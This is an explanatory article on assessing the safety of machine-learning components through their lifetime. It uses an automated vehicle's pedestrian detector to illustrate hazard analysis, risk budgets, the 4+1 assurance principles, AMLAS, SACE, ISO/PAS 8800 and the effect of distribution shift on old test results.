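# Safety principles and lifetime safety assessment for AI-based software

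## What does it mean to assess the safety of AI-based software?

AI-based software is software in which a trained model determines part of its behaviour. In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules, for example that a lift must not move while its doors are open. In machine learning, a developer chooses a general form for the model, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and in a large neural network they are hard to work out afterwards. Such models transcribe speech, support clinical diagnosis and help to drive cars. Where an error could hurt someone, the maker and often a regulator must judge whether the software is safe enough before it is used. Safety assessment means finding what could go wrong, estimating the risk and deciding whether it is acceptable.

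In *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems*, Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues (2021) surveyed 248 studies from January 2010 to March 2020 and found the terminology so inconsistent that it was often hard to tell what a given paper was about. They proposed the term "AI component" for a part of a system that uses AI, and "AI-based system" for a system of software, and possibly hardware, with at least one AI component. Today an AI component is nearly always a trained model. The distinction matters because safety is a property of the whole system. A model that finds pedestrians in photographs cannot injure anyone while it runs on a desktop computer, but it can if it is connected to a car's brakes.

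### Two meanings of "safe"

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The definition follows a long tradition in safety engineering and allows for some risk, because complex technology is rarely free of it. Risk, in the technical sense, is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Acceptability is harder to define, because it depends on who is accepting the risk and what they get in return. Habli treats this as a social question that engineers cannot settle by calculation, and that the people exposed to the risk, or regulators on their behalf, should help answer.

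Safety engineers and AI researchers tend to define harm differently. Safety engineers have traditionally meant physical damage, first to people and then to property, and have more recently added psychological injury and environmental damage. Many AI researchers and policy writers also include discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Safety of Autonomy* that discussions of AI safety focus mostly on non-physical harms such as biased decisions, and that physical harm has received less attention, except from standards bodies. Another large body of AI safety research concerns catastrophes that very capable models might cause. Habli calls the preoccupation with existential threats unhealthy, though researchers in that field would disagree.

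The choice of meaning affects how safety can be assessed. An engineer can trace a physical injury back through a chain of events to a component and put a rough number on each link. Damage to public debate has no comparable chain, or at least no agreed one. Habli still wants assessors to consider the wider harms systematically and to bring them into safety work where they bear on cause and effect, for instance where a protective measure would itself worsen an inequality. Engineers also distinguish harms by intent, treating unintended harm as a safety matter and malicious harm as a security matter.

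### A pedestrian detector

One example is an automated vehicle that carries passengers around a city. One of its AI components is a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs the position of each pedestrian. Hand-written software uses those positions to decide when to brake. The figures that follow are illustrative, but the case is realistic. McDermid and colleagues cite an independent team that built a safety case for a similar emergency braking system, using a University of York method for machine-learned components.

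A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. Here, the hazard is the vehicle moving towards a pedestrian in its path without braking. Harm follows if the pedestrian does not get out of the way and nothing else stops the car. A missed detection is one cause of this hazard, and a failed brake line is another. Usage of the term varies. Habli, for example, calls misreading a "slow down" sign in fog a hazard, which places the hazard at the model's output instead of at the vehicle.

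To estimate how often the hazard will arise, engineers must specify where the vehicle drives. The operational domain, which the car industry calls the "operational design domain", is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which engineers assess it. For the example vehicle, this means streets in one city with a 50 km/h speed limit, by day or under street lighting, in dry weather or rain but not in snow or fog.

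The safety requirement can now be expressed as a number. An encounter is any occasion when the vehicle, inside its operational domain, must brake to avoid a pedestrian. The detector may fail to report the pedestrian before the vehicle comes within 30 metres in at most one encounter in 10,000. The 30 metres is based on the car's stopping distance. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so it travels 7 metres during half a second of processing and brake build-up. It then needs another 19 metres to stop on a wet road, at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. The total is 26 metres, so 30 leaves a small margin. On snow, with a deceleration of 2, the total would be about 55 metres, which is one good reason to exclude snow from the operational domain.

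### From hazard to approval

Civil aviation shaped much of the conventional process. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) outlines this process as a baseline and adds measures for autonomous systems. The process starts with a concept of the system and a criterion for acceptable risk. For the example, suppose the criterion is that missed detections cause no more than one collision with a pedestrian every four years, or 0.25 a year, across a fleet of 1,000 vehicles.

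Engineers first go through the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one were absent, wrong or late. If a vehicle's pedestrian detector misses someone, the vehicle may hit them. If it detects a pedestrian who is not there, the vehicle brakes hard and the car behind may run into it. The engineers list each hazard they find, along with its severity.

They then divide the tolerable risk among the parts of the design. If each vehicle has 200 encounters a year, the fleet has 200,000. A detector that just meets its requirement of one miss in 10,000 encounters will miss 20 of them. If a separate emergency brake, driven by a laser range sensor, catches 99 of every 100 misses, the expected number of collisions is 0.2 a year, which meets the criterion. The detector's requirement comes from this kind of budgeting and makes sense only alongside the other numbers in the budget. Hawkins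 and colleagues ask that requirements at each level preserve the intent of those above them and remain traceable to them, so that a reviewer can trace the detector's figure back to the collision it is meant to prevent.

Throughout the process, engineers also look for common causes, which are single events that defeat several protections at once. The calculation above treats the camera and the laser sensor as failing independently, but heavy rain may degrade both. If the emergency brake then fails to catch one miss in ten, the expected number of collisions rises to two a year, eight times the criterion, even though each device may have looked adequate when engineers tested it alone.

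The team then verifies the system, starting with individual components. They test the detector on images that the developers did not use for training, then the detector together with the braking software, then the complete vehicle in simulation and on a track. At each level, the results must show that the parts meet their allotted requirements.

A safety assessment produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For a vehicle, the top claim might be that it is sufficiently safe on the streets of a particular city. Narrower claims support the top claim, such as that the engineers have found all the relevant hazards and dealt with each, and test reports and analyses support the narrower claims. Many industries draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, so that a reviewer can see which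 evidence supports which claim. The aim is assurance, or justified confidence that the system has the property claimed for it. McDermid and colleagues describe how the safety case then supports a decision about whether to deploy the system, possibly with oversight from a regulator.

Autonomy complicates several of these steps. Streets are so varied that engineers can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario, and they must then argue that they have considered enough scenarios. They must also show what happens when the vehicle leaves its operational domain and no human can take over. Conventional verification compares a component with its specification, but "detect pedestrians" is a poor specification for a trained model because nobody can list everything a pedestrian may look like. Shafaei, Kugele and Osman (2018), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that the training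 data carry the functional requirements implicitly, and that such data are by definition incomplete. The rare, dangerous situations that matter most for safety also tend to be scarce in the data.

Almost every step in this sequence assumes that the system in use is the same as the one approved. The test results apply to one version of the model, with one set of internal numbers, and the figure of 200 encounters applies to particular routes at a particular time. If the operator moves the fleet to streets around schools and the encounters double, the expected collisions rise from 0.2 to 0.4 a year. The fleet then no longer meets its criterion, even though the software hasn't changed and the detector still meets its requirement of one in 10,000.

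The assumption is often tolerable for conventional products. Hand-written code does not change by itself, and when an engineer changes it, there is usually a way to work out which parts are affected. This is much harder for trained models. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues report that even a minor change to the training data can radically change what a model has learned, so that the whole model needs to be validated again.

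The York guidance is careful work, but it still has this gap. Its top claim is that the autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, yet all the activities it prescribes to support that claim take place before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the management of safety during operation to other processes. This division of labour is legitimate, but a developer who completes every activity in the guidance has evidence only about the system as it enters service, while the claim covers its whole operational life. McDermid and colleagues include a step labelled "monitor and update" in their diagram of the wider York framework, but they list the ability to maintain safety through life among the matters that still need work.

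### Two complaints in the literature

The same gap appears briefly in the 2021 survey. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues extracted 94 challenges from 39 papers and sorted them by area of software engineering. Fourteen concerned software quality, and two of those were specifically about software safety. One is the lack of principles for "quality of safety". The other is that assessments are oversimplified because they don't account for the need to remain valid throughout the application's lifetime.

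Two entries out of 94 are weak evidence for a conclusion about a whole field, and the number of papers that mention a problem is a poor measure of its importance. But other figures in the survey suggest the same conclusion. Of the 248 studies, 115 dealt with testing and only 6 with maintenance. The survey's explanation is that most people were still concentrating on building these systems, and that many of the systems were too new to need elaborate maintenance.

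It is harder to say who made the complaints, because the survey kept close to the wording of its primary studies but did not attribute individual challenges to them. It lists nine papers as the sources for software quality as a whole. Two likely candidates are about the safety of autonomous systems. In *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2019) proposed a safety case that engineers update as the system's behaviour evolves, which fits the complaint about lifetime validity well.

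Shafaei and colleagues match the complaint about principles less closely, because they describe a "serious lack of concrete approaches" that work efficiently in practice, and a field can have principles but lack methods. Their work also bears on the question of validity over time. In one of their four driving cases, a system is trained and tested in a country with orderly traffic and then deployed in one with chaotic traffic, where they write that its outputs are no longer reliable. They propose a check that compares each input with the training data and, if the two differ too much, puts the vehicle into a fail-safe mode, such as slowing down or stopping. They assume that engineers know a suitable fail-safe action in advance, and they leave risk assessment out of scope. The other seven sources include a paper on certifying machine learning for safety-critical systems and one on assurance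 for unmanned aircraft, and either could equally be the source of one of the complaints.

Safety engineering already had principles in 2020. Engineers had long known, for example, that they should search for single points of failure and remove them or reduce their effects, and McDermid and colleagues hold that such principles still apply to autonomous systems. The most sensible reading of the complaint about principles is that engineers lacked an agreed account of how to apply them to a component that nobody has fully specified. Six studies in the survey were already proposing or preparing changes to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, largely for this reason.

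Research on the quality of AI-based software has since grown, but it has produced more concepts than evidence. Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software*, searched five databases for work from January 2020 to mid-January 2026 and selected 33 studies from 3,628 records. The largest group, 13 studies, addressed weaknesses in quality models, which are structured lists of the properties good software should have. Much of the criticism concerned ISO/IEC 25059, the 2023 international quality model for AI systems, which critics found too general, with too few metrics and thresholds. Six of the 13 studies extended existing models, five built new ones and two argued for redefining the basic concepts. Hamdani and colleagues judge this work largely theoretical, with case studies mostly in simulated settings, and they found that only two of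 the 33 studies contributed a tool.

This is indirect evidence for the two safety complaints. The search combined terms for AI software with terms such as "quality assurance" and "quality model", but not "safety", so it could have missed papers on safety assurance that didn't also use quality terms. At least one study in the collection deals directly with safety, extending the ISO/IEC model for safety-critical systems by adding three quality dimensions and 35 finer attributes related to safety and data quality. An assessor of the pedestrian detector would still have to decide what value of each attribute is good enough and how long each measurement stays valid.

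## What principles exist for the safety of software that learns?

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly had already set out five principles in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013) when the 2021 survey appeared, so the complaint that safety lacks principles is not literally true. They compared the standards for avionics software (DO-178C), programmable safety systems in general (IEC 61508) and road vehicles (ISO 26262) to find what a safety justification needs under all three, though the standards differ widely in terminology and recommended techniques. They call the set "4+1" because the last principle determines how much evidence the other four need.

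The principles were written for conventional software, and all their examples come from it. How much each principle helps with a pedestrian detector depends on how far it relies on somebody having written the software's rules.

### The 4+1 principles, applied to the detector

**Requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards.** Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, have had a fault called key bounce, in which the software registers one keystroke as several. A nurse who enters 10 millilitres an hour may set the pump to 100. A general requirement that the software be correct would not direct engineers to this fault, so a requirement should name it. For the pedestrian detector, the failures to name include reporting a pedestrian too late or not at all, reporting the wrong position, and reporting someone who is not there. Engineers can write such requirements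 for a trained model about as easily as for ordinary code, because at this stage they consider only the software's outputs.

**Engineers must preserve the intent of the requirements as they break them down into detail.** In September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The high-level requirement that the aircraft must not deploy its spoilers or thrust reversers in the air was sound. The detailed requirements allowed the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and the reversers only if the weight condition held. The pilot had banked the aircraft for an expected cross-wind but met a tail-wind, so only one side carried weight, and the wheels on that side slid on the wet runway without spinning up. Neither condition held, so the software, which met its detailed requirements exactly, did not activate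 the braking devices in time, and two of the 70 people on board died.

*Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, a companion paper by the same researchers, adds that developers must show that each detailed requirement specifies behaviour equivalent to its parent's, as well as tracing it back to that parent. Learning removes most of the levels at which they could show this. Developers go almost directly from "detect pedestrians" to a data set and a score to optimise, so their choice of data and score has to preserve the intent of the original requirement.

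A safety requirement is easy to lose when a team turns it into a performance target. Suppose the team replaces "at most one miss in 10,000 encounters" with "find the pedestrian in 95% of camera frames". One detector might miss every pedestrian in one frame out of twenty, at random, which does little harm because it finds them in the next frame. Another might miss one pedestrian in twenty in every frame, perhaps because they wear dark clothing. Both detectors score 95%, but the second fails in 500 encounters out of 10,000.

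**The software must satisfy its requirements.** Hawkins, Habli and Kelly cite NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed because its software shut down the descent engines too early. Testers had not adequately checked the software's response to brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. With ordinary software, testers can at least measure which parts of the code their tests have exercised. A neural network performs much the same calculation on every image, so testers learn almost nothing from exercising all its code. The evidence that a detector meets its requirement is therefore mostly statistical, and it applies only to conditions that the test images represent.

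**Developers must find and mitigate hazardous behaviour.** Software can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement covers. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave false warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it. But after a restart, the software no longer treated that accelerometer as faulty. When a backup accelerometer also failed, the software started using the first one again.

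An analyst could in principle have found that flaw by studying the design. A trained model has no comparable design to study, so developers must search its outputs for problems. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Sudden changes of dose can seriously harm a patient. In a set of 2,160 cases, the model would have made a large change in 35%, while clinicians had made one in 3%. The developers added a penalty for large changes to the training objective, gave the model the relative change in dose as an input, and retrained it, which reduced the model's rate to 8%.

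That is a real improvement, though the rate is still more than twice the clinicians'. The improvement also depended on someone knowing to look for sudden dose changes. A team working on the pedestrian detector might check whether it relies on a zebra crossing to recognise a person, but only if someone thinks of it.

**Confidence in software must match its contribution to risk.** The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has a computerised protection system and an independent hard-wired one. Because the hard-wired system protects the station if the software fails, the engineers could accept less evidence for the software than if it had been the only protection. In the example vehicle, the laser-triggered emergency brake is the backup. As long as it fails independently of the camera, the detector may miss a hundred times as often as it could without the brake.

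Standards usually recommend sets of techniques for reaching the required confidence, with more demanding sets for riskier functions. Many of these techniques do not suit a trained model. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, notes that the methods for building AI differ greatly from those in conventional safety standards. The IET says developers must fill the gap with other arguments, and that there are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice in AI. This supports the milder reading of the survey's complaint, which is that developers had principles but lacked an agreed way to apply them.

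The 2013 comparison of standards partly explains why. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly found that the standards dealt well with showing that software meets its requirements. They were weaker on preserving intent, and the search for hazardous behaviour in the software itself was discussed least. Learning puts the most strain on those two principles, so the standards gave developers of trained models the least help with the principles that were hardest for them to meet.

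None of the five principles mentions change after release. The principle about intent contains the word "throughout", but it refers to the breakdown of requirements during development. A developer could still read each principle as a condition that must hold for as long as the software is in use. On that reading, if the example fleet moved to streets around schools, its requirements would no longer match its hazards. But the principles do not make anyone responsible for noticing this. This is odd, because the infusion pump evidence came largely from pumps already in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received more than 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps between 2005 and 2009, and there were 87 recalls.

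### Less risk and less uncertainty

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) starts from the mathematics of learning and defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. Risk means that the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known, as with a fair die. Under epistemic uncertainty, the probabilities are themselves unknown or only partly known, because people lack knowledge that they could obtain in principle, though perhaps not in practice. The definition applies only to outcomes above some threshold of severity, so a spam filter that hides an important email is not a safety problem in this sense.

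The distinction matters because training deals with only half of it. Let h be the model, x an input such as a camera image, and y the correct answer for that input. A loss function L assigns a cost to the difference between the model's answer h(x) and y. The expected loss, which statisticians call the risk, is

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

Here f(x, y) is the probability density of each combination of input and correct answer, so the integral weights every error by how often it will occur. Nobody knows f for a city's streets. Developers instead minimise the average loss over m training examples:

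R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A model that does very well on this average can still be unsafe. The examples may come from a different distribution from the one where the model will be used, for instance because the developers collected them in another city. Even if the distribution is right, rare cases hardly affect the average. If 50 of a million training images show wheelchair users at night, a detector that misses all 50 raises its error rate by only 0.005 percentage points. Where the data contain no examples, the model's behaviour depends on the assumptions built into its general form.

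Averages are also a poor guide to small numbers of events. The example fleet has an expected 0.2 collisions a year, but if collisions occur independently, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 18%. The loss function usually measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one, without accounting for injury. Unless the developers change it, missing a person on a distant pavement may increase the loss as much as missing one in front of the car.

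Some decision theorists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty and hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty. They would assign a probability to each possible distribution f and average again over these distributions. Varshney and Alemzadeh keep the distinction, which seems better for safety assessment. The second average depends on guesses that assessors cannot check against the training data, and a single final figure would not show how much it depends on them.

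They then take four strategies from engineering in general and apply them to machine learning.

The first principle is inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, an airship without hydrogen cannot have a hydrogen fire. For machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that people can interpret and inputs that cause the outcome. When they helped IBM predict which employees would resign, the model relied on contract terms from a past company takeover. That pattern was real but would not continue, and the team could discover this only because it could read the model's decision rules. Explaining an opaque model afterwards does not satisfy the principle, because the model does not use the explanation to decide. This rules out the usual neural network for detecting pedestrians. For the example vehicle, the nearest equivalent to inherently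 safe design would be a route without pedestrians.

Safety reserves are the margins that engineers leave in case conditions are worse than expected, as when a bridge can carry several times its intended load. For a trained model, let θ stand for whatever is unknown about the conditions of use, and let R*(θ) be the risk of the best possible model if θ were known. The developers then choose the model h that makes the worst case as small as possible:

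max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

They can also use the ratio R(h, θ) / R*(θ) instead of the difference. Suppose the team is choosing between two detectors and knows only that between 10% and 50% of encounters will happen at night. The invented figures below are misses per 10,000 encounters.

| | By day | At night | Overall, 10% at night | Overall, 50% at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
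| Detector B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

If the test data contain 10% night-time encounters, detector A looks slightly better. But at 50% it is worse than detector B by 0.85 misses per 10,000, while B is never worse than A by more than 0.07. The formula selects B, which also stays within the limit of one miss in 10,000 over the whole range. The formula doesn't guarantee that the selected model will meet this limit, because it compares each model only with the best available one, which may itself be unsafe. The method also protects only against conditions that someone included in the range of θ.

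Varshney and Alemzadeh use a similar ratio for fairness. They suggest, for example, that the risk of harm to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. This would limit how much more often the detector could miss a wheelchair user than another pedestrian.

A system that fails safely stays safe when it cannot do its job. Electrical fuses and dead man's switches on trains work this way. A model can decline to answer when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. In the IBM project, one employee in Australia had gone 17 years without promotion and resembled nobody else in the data, so people examined that case by hand. A car has no time for such a review and can only slow down or stop. Many models report low confidence only near the boundary between two answers, but the distance to that boundary means little for an input far from any training example. A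 detector can therefore be wrong with high confidence about an object unlike any in its training data, so it is better to trigger the fallback when the input is unfamiliar, as in the check that Shafaei and colleagues proposed.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, staff training and warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh add software interfaces that help inexperienced users avoid mistakes when preparing data and tests. They also recommend publishing the data, because people can learn little from the code alone about a system whose behaviour comes from its data. For the pedestrian detector, outside researchers could check whether the published training images leave out any groups of people.

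Developers apply most of these strategies before release, although a fallback has to work for as long as the vehicle is in use. The paper's field data come mainly from a study of surgical robots, in which Alemzadeh and others analysed 14 years of adverse event reports to the FDA to learn which events hurt patients and how surgical teams recovered. But the definition gives a clear reason to keep assessing after release. As a city changes, doubt grows about whether the old test images still represent it, even though the measured error on those images stays the same.

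### What current guidance asks for after deployment

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, turn the principles into AMLAS, a six-stage procedure for building the safety case of a single learned component. They illustrate the stages with a stop-sign detector. AMLAS is the University of York method that an independent team applied to an emergency braking system.

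The engineers first take the component's safety requirements from the analysis of the whole vehicle. The detector must find a stop sign on the planned route in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, the 1% limit could still allow a false stop sign about every ten seconds. That rate is safe only if the software that controls the brakes waits until the detector has reported the same sign in several frames.

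In the second stage, they translate these requirements into terms that suit machine learning. The example uses mean average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects, false alarms and the accuracy of each object's outline. The score must stay at or above 0.90 across specified levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold can rarely capture safety, yet their example relies on one. A detector could miss more signs and keep the same score by raising fewer false alarms. Applying the principle about intent, Paterson and colleagues do require the team to show that reaching the threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

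The third stage concerns the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team must remove signs that British roads do not have. Too few of the images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. In the fourth stage, the developers train several candidate models and record the reasons for their choices. In the fifth stage, verification, testers independent of the developers use data they have kept apart and deliberately filled with difficult cases. One test adds artificial fog until the score drops below 0.90, and the team compares that amount of fog with what it expects on the road. Paterson and colleagues add that mathematical proofs of a network's robustness do not yet scale to the large networks in many industrial products.

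The last stage covers deployment, including every later update. The team checks that the hardware and software in the vehicle match its assumptions. If it compresses the model to fit the vehicle's computer, for example, it must repeat the tests, because compression can reduce accuracy. Paterson and colleagues also prescribe two kinds of monitoring. Automatic monitoring compares the component's performance in use with its requirements and switches to a fallback if the component falls short. People watch for changes in the surroundings or the organisation that make the requirements unsuitable.

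A tool for diagnosing prostate cancer shows why the human review is needed. After it went into clinical use, its team found that the software could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. This hazard was missing from the original analysis, so the team reassessed the hazards. A comparison with the existing requirements would not have revealed it, because none of them covered it. Paterson and colleagues still list as an open question how to build monitoring that keeps the requirements and the evidence valid throughout the software's life. Much the same complaint about lifetime validity appeared in the survey four years earlier.

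SACE, the York guidance from the previous section, covers a whole autonomous system, whereas AMLAS covers one component. Hawkins and colleagues issued version 1.1 of SACE in July 2026, four years after the first version, and mainly changed the verification stage. The top claim still covers the system's entire operational life, but the activities still end before deployment. They include planning for trips outside the operational domain. The vehicle must recognise the boundary, cross it safely and then follow a strategy that minimises risk. This planning helps when snow starts to fall, but not when the streets change in a way that nobody included in the description of the domain, because neither the vehicle nor its operator will recognise that it has left the domain.

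The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument combines these methods into one safety case. Its top level is an ethical argument that the benefits and risks are distributed fairly among everyone affected, and that no group bears only the risks. For the example vehicle, this draws attention to pedestrians, who share the danger with the passengers but get less of the benefit. The lower levels contain an argument about the system, built on SACE, and arguments about the models, built on AMLAS where a model serves a specific purpose. Habli and colleagues call for active monitoring and for updating the safety case as evidence arrives from operation. Their paper sets out the structure of the argument but leaves the procedure for keeping it current to other work. The system argument takes its top claim from SACE, so it has the same gap.

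The car industry's written requirements go further. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers safety-related systems with AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, engineers at Qualcomm, summarises what ISO/PAS 8800 requires after release. Makers must keep monitoring the AI system, have a response ready for unacceptable risks, and approve any modified system again before it returns to the road. The last requirement is the firmest, though it leaves open how much work a small change should require. ISO/PAS 8800 may change soon, since ISO has listed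 it for revision since February 2026.

Abbaspour and colleagues also show how a learned component can escape special safety requirements under ISO 26262, the older car standard. They assessed a driver assistance function that permits hands-off driving on motorways. If its software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, it may prompt the driver to let go of the wheel. Because the driver remains responsible, they gave the function the lowest ISO 26262 rating, which brings no such requirements. Yet they judged that the resulting crash could cause severe injury and that the driver would not easily prevent it. Under ISO 21448, that combination calls for further assessment. A team that set its required confidence from the ISO 26262 rating alone would have collected too little evidence.

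Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The example vehicle uses the second arrangement, with a conventional emergency brake backing up the learned detector. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements, including for the period after deployment.

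Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. These are in the first of its three parts, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, a project that began in May 2024. Part 2 offers guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

Medical regulators included monitoring in their principles earlier. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators coordinate their rules, published ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, found them practically identical to a set that the United States, Britain and Canada had issued in 2021. The principles include understanding the intended use, involving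 people from several disciplines and testing under clinically relevant conditions. They also cover continuous monitoring and retraining, according to *New IMDRF guidance on AI medical device development* by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. They are short statements of good practice, which the UK government presents as a foundation for later standards in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*.

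The IMDRF has begun to add detail to the ten principles. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from April, links them to each step in the life of a device. It has separate sections on operation and monitoring, evaluating performance in real use, and "sunsetting", the retirement of a product. Once it is final, makers will have guidance that covers a device from concept to withdrawal, the span that the survey's complaint concerned. A later section covers makers' legal obligations, which are separate from this guidance.

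### The objection that nobody sets a bar

A developer could follow all this guidance and still not know how good the pedestrian detector has to be. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly ask for confidence in proportion to risk, but do not state how much risk is tolerable. Varshney and Alemzadeh want risk and uncertainty reduced, but set no point at which the developer may stop. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and say that agreeing on one is extremely difficult. Two makers could therefore follow the same process with equal care, and one could release a detector that misses ten times as many pedestrians as the other's.

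Habli and colleagues report that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. They accept that organisations adopt safety cases mainly because the idea looks sound, and that writing one can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006.

A universal number would be wrong for almost every system. One miss in 10,000 is acceptable in the example only because an emergency brake catches most of the misses. Without the brake, the same detector could cause 80 times as many collisions as the fleet's criterion allows. The acceptable rate has to come from the particular system and its surroundings, and the guidance requires makers to work it out and justify it. As Abbaspour and colleagues explain, makers who follow ISO 21448 can also use an external reference point, requiring that the new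 system be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, or no riskier than a competent human driver. They then convert this into a limit such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tighten the component's requirements if tests show a higher rate.

This answers the demand for a single number but leaves makers a lot of discretion, and a precise figure can conceal a weak requirement. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues require the motorway software to judge correctly whether the car is inside its domain at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false judgement in ten hours. The software makes at least five judgements a second, or at least 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% requirement would allow at least 1,800 errors. Unless the two figures measure different things, the percentage is redundant, and a team that tested only the percentage could approve software far worse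 than intended.

The objection is strongest for the period after release. A maker can use the budget for the whole vehicle to derive a limit on the detector's misses at release. None of these principles gives a comparable rule for how old the test results may become, or how far conditions may move from those in the test data, before the approval lapses. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, comes closer by tying measured indicators to individual claims in the safety case, but the maker still has to choose the thresholds.

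## Why does a safety assessment go out of date?

A neural network that nobody modifies will give the same output for the same image in ten years as it does today, but its test results stop being a guide to safety when something the assessors assumed is no longer true. The streets or the people who use the system may have changed. Those people may also react to its outputs in ways that alter the data it later receives. An assessment can also go out of date because engineers discover a hazard that was there all along. Deliberate updates, by the maker or by an outside supplier of the model, are a further cause and need their own controls.

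### Changes in the surroundings

Distribution shift, a difference between the data in use and the data in training and testing, comes in several types, and the type determines how much of an old test engineers can still use. With x again standing for an input and y for its correct answer, there are two ways to factor the probability that the two occur together:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

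P(x) describes which images the camera takes, and P(y | x) gives the probability that each answer is correct for a particular image. P(y) describes how often each answer is correct, and P(x | y) describes what the images look like when a particular answer is correct.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, as when a vehicle drives more at night. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, many more images contain pedestrians near a stadium on match days, but the pedestrians look much as they do elsewhere. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. This should be rare for a pedestrian detector, because what counts as a pedestrian seldom changes. It would happen if the developers had labelled riders of electric scooters as vehicles and the city then required cars to treat them as pedestrians.

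Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in daytime images and 2% in night-time images. (These rates are per image, unlike the limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters.) If 10% of the driving is at night and pedestrians are equally common at all hours, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

In winter it gets dark before the evening rush, and night driving rises to 40%:

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%

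The miss rate has almost tripled, although nobody has changed the model. The team could have predicted this in summer, because the detector's miss rates are still 0.1% by day and 2% at night, and only the share of night driving has changed. If the limit was 0.5%, the team could also have calculated that the detector would exceed it once night driving passed (0.5 − 0.1) / (2 − 0.1), or about 21%. A team that had recorded only the average of 0.29% could not have predicted this, because a detector that missed 0.29% both by day and at night would have the same average, and its miss rate would not change in winter.

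More generally, engineers can correct for covariate shift by weighting each old test result by P_new(x) / P_old(x). In this example, each night-time result gets a weight of 4 and each daytime result a weight of 2/3. The method fails where P_old(x) is zero. If the test images contained no snow, reweighting the results can't show how the software performs in snow.

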